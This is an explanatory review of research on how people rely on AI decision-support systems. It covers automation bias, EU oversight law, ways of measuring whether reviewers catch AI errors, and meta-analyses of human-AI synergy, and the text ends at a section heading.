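# Human reliance on AI decision support: what systematic reviews find in healthcare, finance, national security and public administration

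## What is a human reviewer of AI advice supposed to do?

An AI decision support system gives a recommendation, score or draft to a person who makes the final decision. This person, the human reviewer, can accept, change or reject the output. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks use them to assess loan applicants, and public offices use them to sort claimants. These institutions usually count on the reviewer to notice the system's mistakes before they affect a patient, borrower or claimant.

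The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a typical case in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. A client adviser saw the result and had the authority to change it.

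### Four things that can happen

One of those advisers might open the file of a 52-year-old former machinist whom the algorithm has put in a category that brings him little help. The category is either right or wrong for him, and the adviser either keeps it or changes it, so there are four possible cases.

| | The adviser accepts the category | The adviser overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | A correct decision | Underreliance: she rejects advice that was right |
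| The AI is wrong | Overreliance: she accepts advice that was wrong | A catch, provided her own choice is right |

The proviso in the last cell matters because there are three categories. The adviser may sense that the algorithm has misjudged the machinist and override it, but move him to another wrong category, which leaves him no better off. The catch rate therefore counts only the wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. Its counterpart, the false-override rate, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who overrides everything will never over-rely on the AI but will also reject every good recommendation.

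Overreliance and underreliance describe what happened in a case, and researchers have separate terms for the tendencies behind them. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own search and checking. It can produce an error of commission, where the reviewer acts on wrong advice. For example, the adviser confirms the machinist's category although his work history, two pages further on, contradicts it. It can also produce an error of omission, where the reviewer misses something that the system did not flag. If the machinist has a back injury and the algorithm's input form has no field for it, the adviser misses it because nothing on the screen prompts her to ask about his health, as she once would have. Omission errors fit the table only if one treats the system's silence as advice that nothing needs attention, and a study that counts only responses to explicit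 recommendations leaves them out.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. An adviser who saw the system misclassify three people last week may start to overrule it on files where it is right. The same person can show both tendencies. Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes, so an adviser with a low opinion of older workers might accept the machinist's category but contest the same category for a 25-year-old.

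A researcher cannot identify any of these tendencies from the table alone. An adviser who carefully studied the whole file and independently reached the same wrong conclusion as the algorithm is in the same cell as one who never opened the file. To tell them apart, the researcher needs to know what each adviser would have decided without the advice.

Trust is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure, whereas reliance is behaviour that can be observed in the record of decisions. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish offices discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser in such an office could think the algorithm worthless and still accept every category it produced. Conversely, a doctor who thinks highly of a diagnostic system may overrule it because she, unlike the system, has examined the patient. A survey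 in which staff report healthy scepticism toward an AI system is therefore weak evidence that they catch its errors.

All of this assumes that someone can establish whether the AI was right. A biopsy can do that for a suspected tumour, but no comparable test can show how much help an unemployed machinist should get. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this complicates enforcement, because for many of the decisions that humans oversee it will be difficult and perhaps impossible to identify the unbiased true outcome, and without one it is hard to prove that automation bias occurred. Experimenters face the same difficulty, and they tend to pick tasks with known correct answers.

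### An older problem than AI

The question first arose with aviation and other automated machinery. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Laux and Ruschemeier also write that automation bias was well documented in aviation long before large language models, and they point to later research on it in medicine, personnel selection, national security and public administration.

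The reviewer's job changed somewhat when automation moved from cockpits to offices. A pilot often has only seconds to take over from a machine that is already acting. The adviser with the machinist's file receives a recommendation, and nothing happens until she signs. That should make her task easier, but whether it does has to be tested.

### What the law requires

The question matters in practice because two of the main European laws on automated decisions depend on a person doing more than signing off.

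The older one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. Article 22 (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards must be in place, which may include the right to obtain human intervention, according to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

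Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision may fall outside it if a person takes part. This gives organisations a reason to include a human reviewer even if the reviewer never catches an error. The EDPS says that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to apply effective oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, and the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

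The newer instrument, the EU's AI Act, was adopted in 2024 and applies its heaviest duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these include systems in critical areas of public administration, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, providers (the organisations that develop a system) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent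 people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...", which it calls automation bias. The provision singles out AI decision support, meaning systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier norm of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so algorithm aversion is not mentioned. Article 14 also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it.

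Laux and Ruschemeier also object to placing the duty to enable awareness on the provider, because the reviewer works for the deployer, the hospital, bank or agency that uses the system. Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. But automation bias also has individual and organisational causes, and a software company has little control over workloads in a Polish employment office. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being prepared under the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. If standards bodies do this, the quality of that research will also matter for compliance.

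As of October 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to the National Law Review include AI for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

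Some smaller changes in the Omnibus also bear on reviewers:

- A system that was already on the market before the new dates escapes the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 regardless, so a caseworker could go on using an older tool for almost four more years before the Act's oversight rules reach it.
- For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, which include the oversight article, where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection.
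- Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, and need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still under negotiation after the Omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What regulators expect of the reviewer

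The statutes do not say what a good reviewer does in practice, and the EDPS paper gives the fullest answer from a European regulator. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's active involvement is more than a formality and improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By the second definition, even a diligent reviewer's oversight is not effective if it does not improve outcomes.

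Drawing on 2024 work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means to intervene in the system, access to the information required to evaluate its output, and the agency to actually override it when appropriate. She also needs what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected rather than meeting a throughput target. The Polish advisers formally met the first condition. They struggled with the second because the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge how accurate they were for an individual, and they failed the third in offices where managers forbade overrides.

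Much of this is the employer's responsibility. The EDPS wants reviewers to have time in proportion to the judgement involved, since deciding whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than confirming that it shows a person driving. It also wants them to be trained in how the system works and shown examples of its failures. Reviewers should also know which kind of mistake is worse. In banking that may be a false alarm that blocks a legitimate payment, and in breast screening it may be a missed cancer. Where a decision has no objective answer, reviewers need criteria for a good decision. They must also be able to overrule the system without fearing for their jobs.

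Even with all this in place, the EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective algorithm. It also calls for standard metrics to establish whether oversight detects and corrects errors, which neither Article 22 nor Article 14 provides.

### Systematic reviews, meta-analyses and their vocabulary

Many experiments have now tested whether human reviewers meet these expectations, and their results disagree. A systematic review tries to collect all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure. The research team states the question and the rules for including a study, searches databases with a published list of search terms, screens the results against the rules, and extracts the same facts from each study that passes. The team usually also rates how far each study can be trusted. In an ordinary literature survey, the writer chooses what to discuss, but a systematic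 review should let another team repeat the search and find roughly the same studies.

A meta-analysis computes a weighted average of the numerical results from the studies in a systematic review, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. Not every systematic review includes one, because the studies may have measured things too different to average.

In this literature, augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone, and synergy means that the two together perform better than either alone. Suppose caseworkers get 70 files in 100 right by themselves and the AI alone gets 80 right. If the caseworkers get 76 right with the AI's help, that is augmentation but not synergy, and on accuracy alone the office would have done better to let the AI decide. If they get 84 right, that is synergy. To tell the two apart, a study needs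 an AI-alone arm, which is a record of how the AI would have done on the same cases with no human involved.

Studies score performance on different scales, so meta-analysts convert the results to a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right) \cdot \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

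Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two group averages, $s$ is their pooled standard deviation, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. If 20 caseworkers with AI average 75 points, 20 without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the standardized difference is 0.5 before the correction and g is 0.49 after it. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though what counts as large in practice depends on how much each point matters.

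The last term, heterogeneity, is how much the studies' results disagree. Some disagreement is due to chance, because each study samples different people and cases. I² is the share of the variation between study results that reflects real differences and not sampling error. Its usual formula is $I^2 = (Q - (k-1))/Q$, where $k$ is the number of studies and $Q$ is the sum of their squared distances from the pooled average, each weighted by the study's precision. If the results differed only by chance, $Q$ would be about $k-1$. With ten studies and a $Q$ of 36, I² is (36 − 9)/36, or 75%, so three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, perhaps in the task, the people or the AI. I² is a proportion and does not give the size of those differences, so very large studies can have a high I² even when their results are close together. When I² is high and the results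 are also far apart, the pooled average may combine settings where the AI helped with settings where it did harm, and describe none of them well.

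## How can one tell whether a reviewer is an effective check?

Three numbers are enough to compare a reviewer with the unreviewed AI: the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and her false-override rate (f). The AI gets a share e of all cases wrong, and she leaves 1 − c of those uncorrected. It gets 1 − e right, and she spoils a share f of those. The final error rate is therefore

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

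Without her it would be e. She lowers it only if the errors she removes, ec, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − e)f, or in other words if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

In a hypothetical benefits office, every decision is to grant or refuse, and the AI is wrong in 10% of files. The caseworker catches 40% of the wrong outputs and overturns 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 files, she corrects 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes but overturns 45 of its 900 correct outputs. That leaves 105 wrong decisions, an error rate of 10.5%, which is slightly worse than the 10% without her review. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides can cancel the benefit of a decent catch rate.

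The same caseworker would be useful next to a worse AI and harmful next to a better one:

| AI error rate | Final error rate with this caseworker | c/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 4 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9 |
| 1% | 5.55% | 99 |

Her ratio is 8 in every row. With the 1% AI, she increases errors more than fivefold. She would reduce them only if she overturned fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs while still catching 40% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who reduces errors can therefore start adding them when her office switches to a more accurate AI, even if she works exactly as before.

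The calculation assumes that the decision is binary and that the reviewer replaces every error she catches with the right answer. With three categories, as in the Polish employment offices, an override counts towards c only if she picks the right one. The table also assumes that the caseworker behaves the same way with all three systems, which is doubtful. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. If caseworkers do the same, both c and f would probably fall as the AI improves, and a reviewer's rates with one system would not reliably predict her rates with the next.

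Schoeffer and colleagues do the same accounting, but start from how often the person follows the AI. One of their results is useful to an office that logs overrides but does not know which outputs were wrong. In binary decisions, staff who override more than twice as often as the AI errs will always do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and caseworkers change its output in 12%, they correct mistakes in at most 5% of cases and introduce new ones in at least 7%.

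Staying under that limit is only weak evidence that a reviewer is effective, though. When an AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer accepts 70% of its recommendations, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations she accepts. If she cannot tell good recommendations from bad and overrides at random, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an expected accuracy of 58%. Any reviewer who cannot tell them apart has equal catch and false-override rates, and she cannot be expected to improve on an AI that is right more than half the time. Her best policy is to accept everything, which means her review changes no decisions.

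### When one mistake is worse than the other

In practice, some errors usually do more harm than others, though this section has counted them equally so far. Suppose an AI sorts scans into "clear" and "suspicious", and a missed disease does five times the harm of a false alarm. A radiologist reviews 1,000 scans that the AI has cleared, with the same rates as the caseworker above. The AI has missed a disease in 100 of these patients, which makes 500 units of harm if a false alarm counts as one unit. She finds 40 of the missed cases and wrongly recalls 45 healthy patients, which leaves 60 misses and 45 false alarms, or 345 units. Her review is well worth having because it reduces the total harm, even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 105.

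In general, if a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, reviewing the cleared scans pays when

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e \cdot k}$$

where e, c and f refer to the cleared scans only. For k = 5 and e = 10%, the ratio has to exceed 1.8 rather than 9. For the scans that the AI has marked suspicious, k moves to the other side, because a wrongful override there creates a miss. The ratio then has to exceed 45, and a radiologist with a ratio of 8 does considerable damage. A hospital in this position might let her add findings freely and ask for a second opinion before she removes one. An overall accuracy figure, which mixes the two groups of scans, would give it no reason to.

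### What experiments count instead

Few experiments report c and f in this form. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which doesn't show how the person reached it. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical changes to the interface of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Both raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first change, people catch every AI error but also overturn more than half of the correct outputs, while with the second they accept 90% of recommendations and catch no errors. The two changes are equally good by final accuracy, although both teams do worse than the AI would alone.

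Eight studies reported an agreement rate and eight a switching rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas:

$$\text{Agreement rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the AI's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{Switching rate} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

A reviewer who agrees with a 90% accurate AI 90% of the time may have caught all its errors, or she may have accepted them all and overturned ten correct outputs in every hundred. Her agreement rate also includes cases where she would have given the same answer without the AI. The switching rate excludes those by counting only cases where she first disagreed, but it does not distinguish switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one.

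Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures to fix both problems. The participant first decides alone, then sees the advice, then makes a final decision. Cases where person and AI agreed from the start drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the person relied on. Two scores come from the rest:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the AI right}}$$

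$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the AI wrong}}$$

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues measured both in a study of 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a text classifier that predates large language models. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was about 72% and relative AI reliance only about 30%. They mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was 55.5% alone and 53.9% with advice. Another group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, with no significant difference in relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis, however, list explanations of this type among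 the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

Both scores have since become popular. Ten of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used relative AI reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used both scores to test how bias in an AI affects the people it advises. Relative self-reliance is easy to mistake for a catch rate, but it is usually much higher because it omits every case in which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. An institution most needs a check in those cases and does not have one. If the reviewer never changes an answer that matches the AI's, her catch rate is her relative self-reliance multiplied by her unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

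In the hotel-review experiment, participants' relative self-reliance of 72% corresponds to a catch rate of only about 40%, if they were about as accurate unaided on the classifier's errors as on the other reviews. The same reasoning gives a false-override rate of about 31%, so the ratio of catch rate to false-override rate is about 1.3. That was enough to beat the AI in the experiment because Schemmer and colleagues had selected the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. At the classifier's ordinary error rate of 14%, the ratio would have to exceed 6.

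The method also needs an initial decision. Of the 22 studies, 20 collected one, but many workplaces never ask for it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it.

### Definitions of appropriate trust

Inconsistent vocabulary makes results even harder to compare. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists how three schools of measurement label the same behaviour. When a person abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice, this is appropriate reliance under the oldest approach and correct AI reliance in the terms of Schemmer and colleagues. It is "beneficial over-reliance" under a third approach, which looks at how far technology dominates the decision.

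Trust is a worse indicator because papers define it inconsistently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Sixteen use the term "calibrated trust", eight use "appropriate reliance" and six use "warranted trust", often with several definitions for one term. Some of the papers define appropriate trust as a match between how well the user thinks the system performs and how well it does perform. Others define it by behaviour, as the share of tasks in which participants used the model's prediction when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. One definition quoted in the review calls trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's capability could change the trust. "Justified" trust requires that the user can predict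 what the model will decide.

A caseworker might read in the manual that the AI is 90% accurate, believe it, and accept every output. Her trust is appropriate by the first definition because her belief matches the system's performance, and she scores 90% by the behavioural definition. But her trust is unwarranted if it would stay the same after the system deteriorated, and she catches none of the AI's errors. A claim that a training course or interface "improved appropriate trust" therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers measured it.

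### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in the literature. When a person with AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers speak of underreliance, because it seems that she should have followed the AI more. Yet when they go through the cases, they often find that overreliance caused most of the loss. Both descriptions can be true of the same data, because "reliance" covers both how often she follows the AI and whether she follows it in the right cases.

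To separate them, Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare her actual score, B, with three others:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the human's own judgement.
- The rational benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two case by case, using all the available information.
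- The third score, Rᵐ, is the best that this ideal decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The possible gain from combining human and AI is Δ = R − R₀, and the shortfall has two parts:

$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a caseworker and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no files, the AI is right in 60 of them, and the files contain enough information for an ideal reader to get all 100 right. Always following the AI gets 60 right, so the possible gain is 40 files. The caseworker follows the AI in 70 files and gets 66 right. An ideal reader who had to follow it 70 times would accept all 60 good recommendations and ten bad ones, and get 90 right. So the caseworker loses ten files (25% of the possible gain) by following the AI too often, and 24 files (60%) by following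 it on the wrong files. A warning to be more sceptical could recover at most the ten. To recover the other 24, she needs a way to recognise the files where the AI tends to fail.

This changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this caused very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting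 them. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether human reviewers can improve on an AI's decisions.

Because the framework scores payoffs, researchers can also account for one mistake being worse than another by giving it a bigger penalty. The framework's weak point is its benchmark. When every case is different, as with written reviews, nobody knows how much an ideal reader could have inferred. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues use an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as if they had been knowable in advance, which exaggerates what a reviewer could have achieved. They report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious estimate.

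### What a reviewer needs before she can be effective

A low catch rate can have several causes, and each of the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS borrowed points to a different one. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive the conditions from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action of hers would avert it (causal power), she knows of the risk and of that action (epistemic access), she can decide on the action and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

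A reviewer lacks causal power if she has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or objections that her workplace ignores by default. Her catch rate and false-override rate are then both zero, so the final error rate is the AI's. A reviewer without epistemic access may override many outputs, but more or less at random. She can also lack self-control through no fault of her own, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

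Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. It would follow that an institution cannot fairly blame a reviewer for missing an error if it gave her neither the information nor the authority to correct it. The list is less helpful as a test of effectiveness, because Sterz and colleagues count epistemic access as sufficient when the reviewer knows enough to achieve her objectives. Someone still has to test whether she does by giving her cases with known errors and counting how many she catches.

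After a 2025 seminar, a larger group that included two of the same researchers developed the idea further. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) still require a reviewer to understand when to act and have the control to do so, but they judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the reviewer takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the reviewer has to spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. For synergy, the reviewer must also leave good outputs alone.

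Besides human factors such as motivation and skill, they also consider technical factors such as the interface and organisational factors such as the time available. They spread oversight over more people, and correcting single outputs in real time is only one layer of it. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and safety officers watch for drift in the system's performance. A radiologist who misses most individual errors might still report a pattern that gets the system retrained, a contribution that a catch rate would not include.

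### The objection that reliance is the wrong yardstick

Some researchers doubt that any of these scores is the right thing to measure, at least in medicine. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper that also criticises their own earlier work, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task are all based on the assumption that a user accepts or rejects an output. Clinicians often do neither. They may follow part of a treatment recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is, or use an AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or explain it to a patient. In a real hospital, a wrong AI diagnosis might even prompt a doctor to order a test that leads to better care. An experiment that ends when she selects a diagnosis would miss this and record only that the AI misled her.

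This is a good objection to many experiments, but it is a much weaker objection to the catch rate than to the agreement rate, because the formula at the start of this section uses only the final decision and the truth. If the AI's wrong diagnosis leads to a test and the test leads to the right diagnosis, the error has been caught, and a study that follows the patient for long enough can count it. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend something similar. They would have radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, and would measure how the AI affects the clinician's end goals. They do not want to abandon reliance measures altogether, and they accept that calibrating reliance is essential when opaque or error-prone systems perform tasks on which people's lives depend.

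Evidence that a tool is useful does not show that it is safe. A hospital that tells a regulator "a doctor checks every result" is making a claim about errors, and it cannot support that claim by showing that doctors like the tool or find it useful for explaining things to patients. It is harder to measure whether doctors catch errors when a system gives no single recommendation, such as one that drafts clinical letters. If a doctor fixes two mistakes in a draft and overlooks a third, whether that counts as a catch depends on whether the researcher is counting letters or mistakes.

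## Do a human and an AI together decide better than the AI alone?

An institution that wants to know whether human reviewers improve an AI's decisions should compare the AI's results with and without review. Researchers more often compare the human and AI together with the person working alone (the test for augmentation) or with whichever of the two does better alone (the test for synergy). These comparisons can give different results. Suppose that staff alone get 85 files in 100 right, the AI alone gets 70, and staff who see the AI's advice get 80. The advice has made the staff less accurate and there is no synergy, but the staff have cut the AI's errors from 30 to 20.

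### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled the evidence twice. Their 2024 paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. The tasks ranged from diagnosing patients to spotting fake reviews, and few of the AI systems were generative. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results bear directly on AI decision support.

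The second meta-analysis covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers under a protocol fixed in advance. Their release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Papers could qualify without testing the AI alone, and most did not test it, so only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow a test of synergy.

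The table gives the pooled results as Hedges' g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024, all tasks | 2024, decision tasks | AutoAnalysis, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| The AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) | No value in the text |

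Both times, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. Results varied widely around these averages, with I² above 92% for every synergy and augmentation figure. In the 2024 data, the synergy estimate for creation tasks such as writing a summary was positive (g = 0.19), but it is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

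In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. The generative-AI studies do not continue that trend, although they differ from the earlier studies in many ways besides date. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, their newer synergy estimate changed from −0.35 to −0.20, which is close to the 2024 figure and still clearly negative.

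### The comparison that matters for a reviewer

The bottom row of the table, which Vaccaro and colleagues report only in their 2024 supplement, bears most directly on whether a human reviewer adds anything. On average, people with AI did slightly better than the AI alone, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence does not settle whether the people helped. People with AI beat the AI alone in 165 of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, and did worse in the other 150.

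That average of 0.30 combines two very different situations. Where the AI was better than the people to begin with, giving a person the final decision made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.53). Where the people were better, their final decisions were much better than the AI's (g = 2.20). An office should look at the figure that matches its own situation rather than the average.

The form of the decision also seems to matter. For yes-or-no decisions, such as granting or refusing a benefit, the estimate against the AI alone was −0.17, not clearly different from zero. It was −0.77 when people gave a number, such as a house price, and 0.87 when they chose among several categories. The three types of decision also differed in how good the people and the AI were, so the form of the decision may not explain the differences.

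For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues list the comparison with the AI alone as a secondary outcome of AutoAnalysis, but their text gives no pooled value for it and no separate synergy value for decision tasks. The missing pooled value should be no lower than about −0.35, because the AI alone can never outperform the better of the two, human or AI. For decisions, the true value may be close to that, because the AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on those tasks and so was the better of the two in most cases. On creation tasks the two were about equally good.

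Accounts of these results often mix up the baselines. MIT's announcement of the first paper, GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024), says that human-AI teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own." Few readers would guess from this that the estimate for that comparison was positive. The 2024 paper itself says, in effect, that the combinations did worse than either the human or the AI alone, which cannot be literally true of the average if they also beat humans by 0.64. The researchers compared the combinations with whichever was better, the human or the AI alone, and found that the combinations did worse.

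Measuring only how much AI help improves people's decisions can hide the fact that the AI would do better alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models from 2024. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, would have been more accurate alone than the people it assisted.

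### Who was better to begin with

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone was also the strongest predictor of synergy in the 2024 data. The combination outperformed both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. Two of them came out like this:

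| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI got 27 cases in 100 wrong. With the birds, only 10 errors per 100 cases remained in the final decisions, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, 31 errors remained, so for every 100 cases people made four more correct outputs wrong than they corrected errors. A hospital or bank that tested only the software would have seen 73% accuracy in both tasks and learned nothing about whether its reviewers would reduce errors or add to them.

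People who mostly stick to their own judgement will end up about as accurate as they are alone, which does no harm if they are better than the AI but a great deal if they are worse. That could account for the losses, but not for the bird task, where people and AI together reached 90% although neither managed more than 81% alone. To do that, people had to recognise when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling which cases to leave to the AI, but their meta-analysis does not test this hypothesis.

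If this is right, it weakens the usual reason for having a human reviewer. Institutions tend to buy an AI because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. As AI systems improve, more workplaces will resemble the hotel review task and fewer will resemble the bird task.

### Does "no synergy" mean that the reviewer is no check?

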